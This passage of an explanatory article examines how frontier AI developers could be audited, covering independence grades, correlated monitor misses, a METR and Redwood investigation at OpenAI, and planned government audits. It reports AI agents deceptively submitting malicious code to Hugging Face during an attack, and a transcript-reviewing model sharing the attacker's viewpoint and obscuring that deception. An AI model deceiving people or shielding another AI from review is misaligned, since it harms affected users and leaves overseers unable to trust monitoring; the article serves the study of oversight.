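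Audit results can go out of date within days, so Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions change. Some of them work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and could benefit from a larger market for audits, but they openly acknowledge how little the cheaper levels of audit can guarantee.

### Auditors inside the company

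A company's own auditors could notice changes sooner. They are employees or contractors who check the company's controls and report to its board, so the managers they examine don't control what the board hears. Large listed companies and banks usually have them. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) considers how internal auditors would work in frontier AI.

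Audits can examine the model, the systems around it or the company's governance. A systems audit might check whether the company would notice someone copying the model's weights, and a governance audit might check whether the safety team can stop a release in practice. Model audits give the most direct information about dangerous capabilities, but they are expensive, can delay releases and quickly go out of date. Governance changes more slowly, so a finding that nobody has the authority to stop a release may stay true for years.

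Gomez and colleagues favour a chief audit executive on the company's staff who brings in outside specialists. The executive could see the most sensitive material, while the specialists would see only what they needed. The EU's Code of Practice already requires signatories to make someone responsible for assuring the board that the company manages systemic risk properly, although it doesn't require that person to be an internal auditor.

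This arrangement could have helped OpenAI, where the leaders handling the July incident didn't know what another team had seen in May. An internal auditor with access to both teams might have made the connection. But the board can ignore its auditors, and the public may never hear what they found. Brundage and colleagues don't consider internal auditors independent enough to reassure outsiders.

### Grading independence

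Auditors who aren't employees can still be dependent in less obvious ways. In September 2026, Ghanem and Al-Bander proposed grading an audit's independence from 0 to 3 in three respects.

An audit can be graded on three criteria, with the lowest grade applying to the whole audit. The first is who controls the auditor. A company that reviews itself gets 0, while an auditor gets 3 if someone other than the company appoints and pays it and it has enforceable rights of access. The second is how much technology the auditor's AI tools share with the system being audited. The third is who could have altered the evidence. An AI agent's own account of its actions gets 0, ordinary logs under the developer's control get 1, and the top grade requires technical protection against fabrication from the moment the record is made.

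A simple calculation shows how much shared technology can weaken an audit. Suppose a developer's monitor misses 20% of dangerous actions, and so does the auditor's. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss the same action 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If the mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, the formula that Ghanem and Al-Bander use gives

0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.12

or 12%. With a correlation of 1, the figure is 20%, and the auditor's monitor adds nothing.

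Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate that a conventional internal audit of an AI agent would reveal only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. This figure comes from a mathematical model that assumes, among other things, that 90% of the misses by an AI auditor from the same model family share a cause with the agent's own misses. The figure illustrates how much shared technology could weaken an audit, but nobody has measured it in real audits.

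Using the lowest grade as the overall result makes sense when any one weakness could ruin the audit, but it hides improvements. An audit with grades of 3, 3 and 1 gets the same overall result as one with three 1s, so readers should ask for all three grades.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research's investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in shows what outsiders can do with unusually good access. Three people worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days between 29 July and 16 August 2026, instead of the two days they had planned.

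The extra time gave the investigators much more material to work from. METR reports that on the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI gave them a broader set, which brought the total to about 1,300. They significantly expanded and revised their report as a result.

They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. But they could not search OpenAI's systems directly and had to ask for data. They also could not question the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

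The two sides agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered. The terms excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the quality of its own investigation and its plans to prevent another incident. The investigation therefore produced a valuable account of the agents' behaviour, but not a verdict on OpenAI's safety practices.

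OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general terms of the investigation. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, apart from cases marked in the text. This is a good way to handle secrecy, since readers can at least see where important information is missing.

METR took no payment, although it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. It also acknowledges that its investigators knew their report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some decisions during drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions. An auditor who needs an invitation has a reason to be polite even without a fee. A legal right of access would remove much of that pressure.

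The investigation would get a low grade on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, no higher than 1, because its evidence came from logs that OpenAI controlled. The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent had deceptively submitted malicious code to Hugging Face. The investigators caught that mistake but expect that they missed others. Readers therefore depend on OpenAI's records and model more than they would in a stricter audit, though the low grade doesn't mean that the findings are wrong, and the company's willingness to hand over embarrassing transcripts counts in its favour.

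### The audits that governments are planning

Illinois's yearly audits, due to start in 2028, will be the first that an American state requires of frontier developers. They will mainly check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, so a developer that promises little can pass easily. They could still expose a skipped test or a missing risk rating, the kind of lapse that OpenAI's critics had to look for in public documents.

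It isn't clear who will do this work. An accounting firm knows how to check whether staff followed a procedure, but it may not be able to tell a serious hacking test from a weak one. AI researchers could tell, but many of them own shares in the companies they would be auditing. Brundage and colleagues fear that excluding all shareholders would leave too few qualified people, so they suggest that a lead auditor without shares in the company could hire specialists and disclose the specialists' interests.

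The small number of frontier developers causes another problem. In other fields, an audit firm's independence comes into question when one client provides more than about 10% or 15% of its fees. If a firm specialised in frontier AI and audited six developers for equal fees, each would provide

1 ÷ 6 ≈ 17%

of its income. The firm would need at least seven such clients to stay under 15% and eleven to stay under 10%, or it would have to find other work.

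A yearly audit may also be too slow. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, which would mean three releases between one audit and the next. If a developer skipped a test in March, an auditor who visits the following January might discover this only after customers have been using the model for ten months.

The White House accord has a much shorter timetable. Its deadline for hiring auditors, 31 December 2026, comes a month before the minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due. Companies will therefore choose auditors before they know exactly what the auditors should check. Early appointments could still be useful if the auditors help identify weak controls. But having developers hire their own auditors repeats the arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat.

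California's governor proposed mandatory third-party oversight on 18 November. The proposal is not yet law, so legislators can still decide who appoints the auditors and whether the auditors must test models. The state could collect a fee from developers, choose the auditors itself and pay a second team to repeat some of the tests.

### Capture, cost and secrecy

Critics of mandatory audits worry that developers will capture the auditors, who will then issue reassuring certificates. The Gujarat experiment shows that this happens and that better incentives can greatly reduce it. Random assignment would be harder in frontier AI, because perhaps only two or three teams can assess a model's biological capabilities. A regulator could still choose among them, and repeat checks need only a second team that is independent of the first.

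Fees are a weaker objection. A level 2 audit at $1 million would cost a developer with $500 million in annual revenue about 18 hours of revenue. The estimate may be too low, since METR and Redwood used $400,000 of computing in six days, but the developer could afford even several times as much. Delay could cost far more. If a new model would bring in $5.5 million a day, holding it back for a two-week audit would cost $77 million. Auditors can avoid some of this delay by examining governance and security between releases, and by starting model tests while the developer is still running its own.

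Developers have good reasons for secrecy. An auditor's laptop could contain model weights, instructions for an attack or a competitor's plans, and the same few auditors may work for several rivals. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors and potential buyers. They recommend similar precautions, such as having auditors work on the developer's premises, as METR and Redwood did, and limiting the most sensitive material to part of the team. Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret from the developer.

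Technology may eventually let an evaluator test a model without either party seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried such a system, but so far only on small models that customers don't use. Until these systems work on frontier models, some developers will probably refuse access to parts of their work. Brundage and colleagues say that if a company refuses without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion rather than leave that part out of the report.
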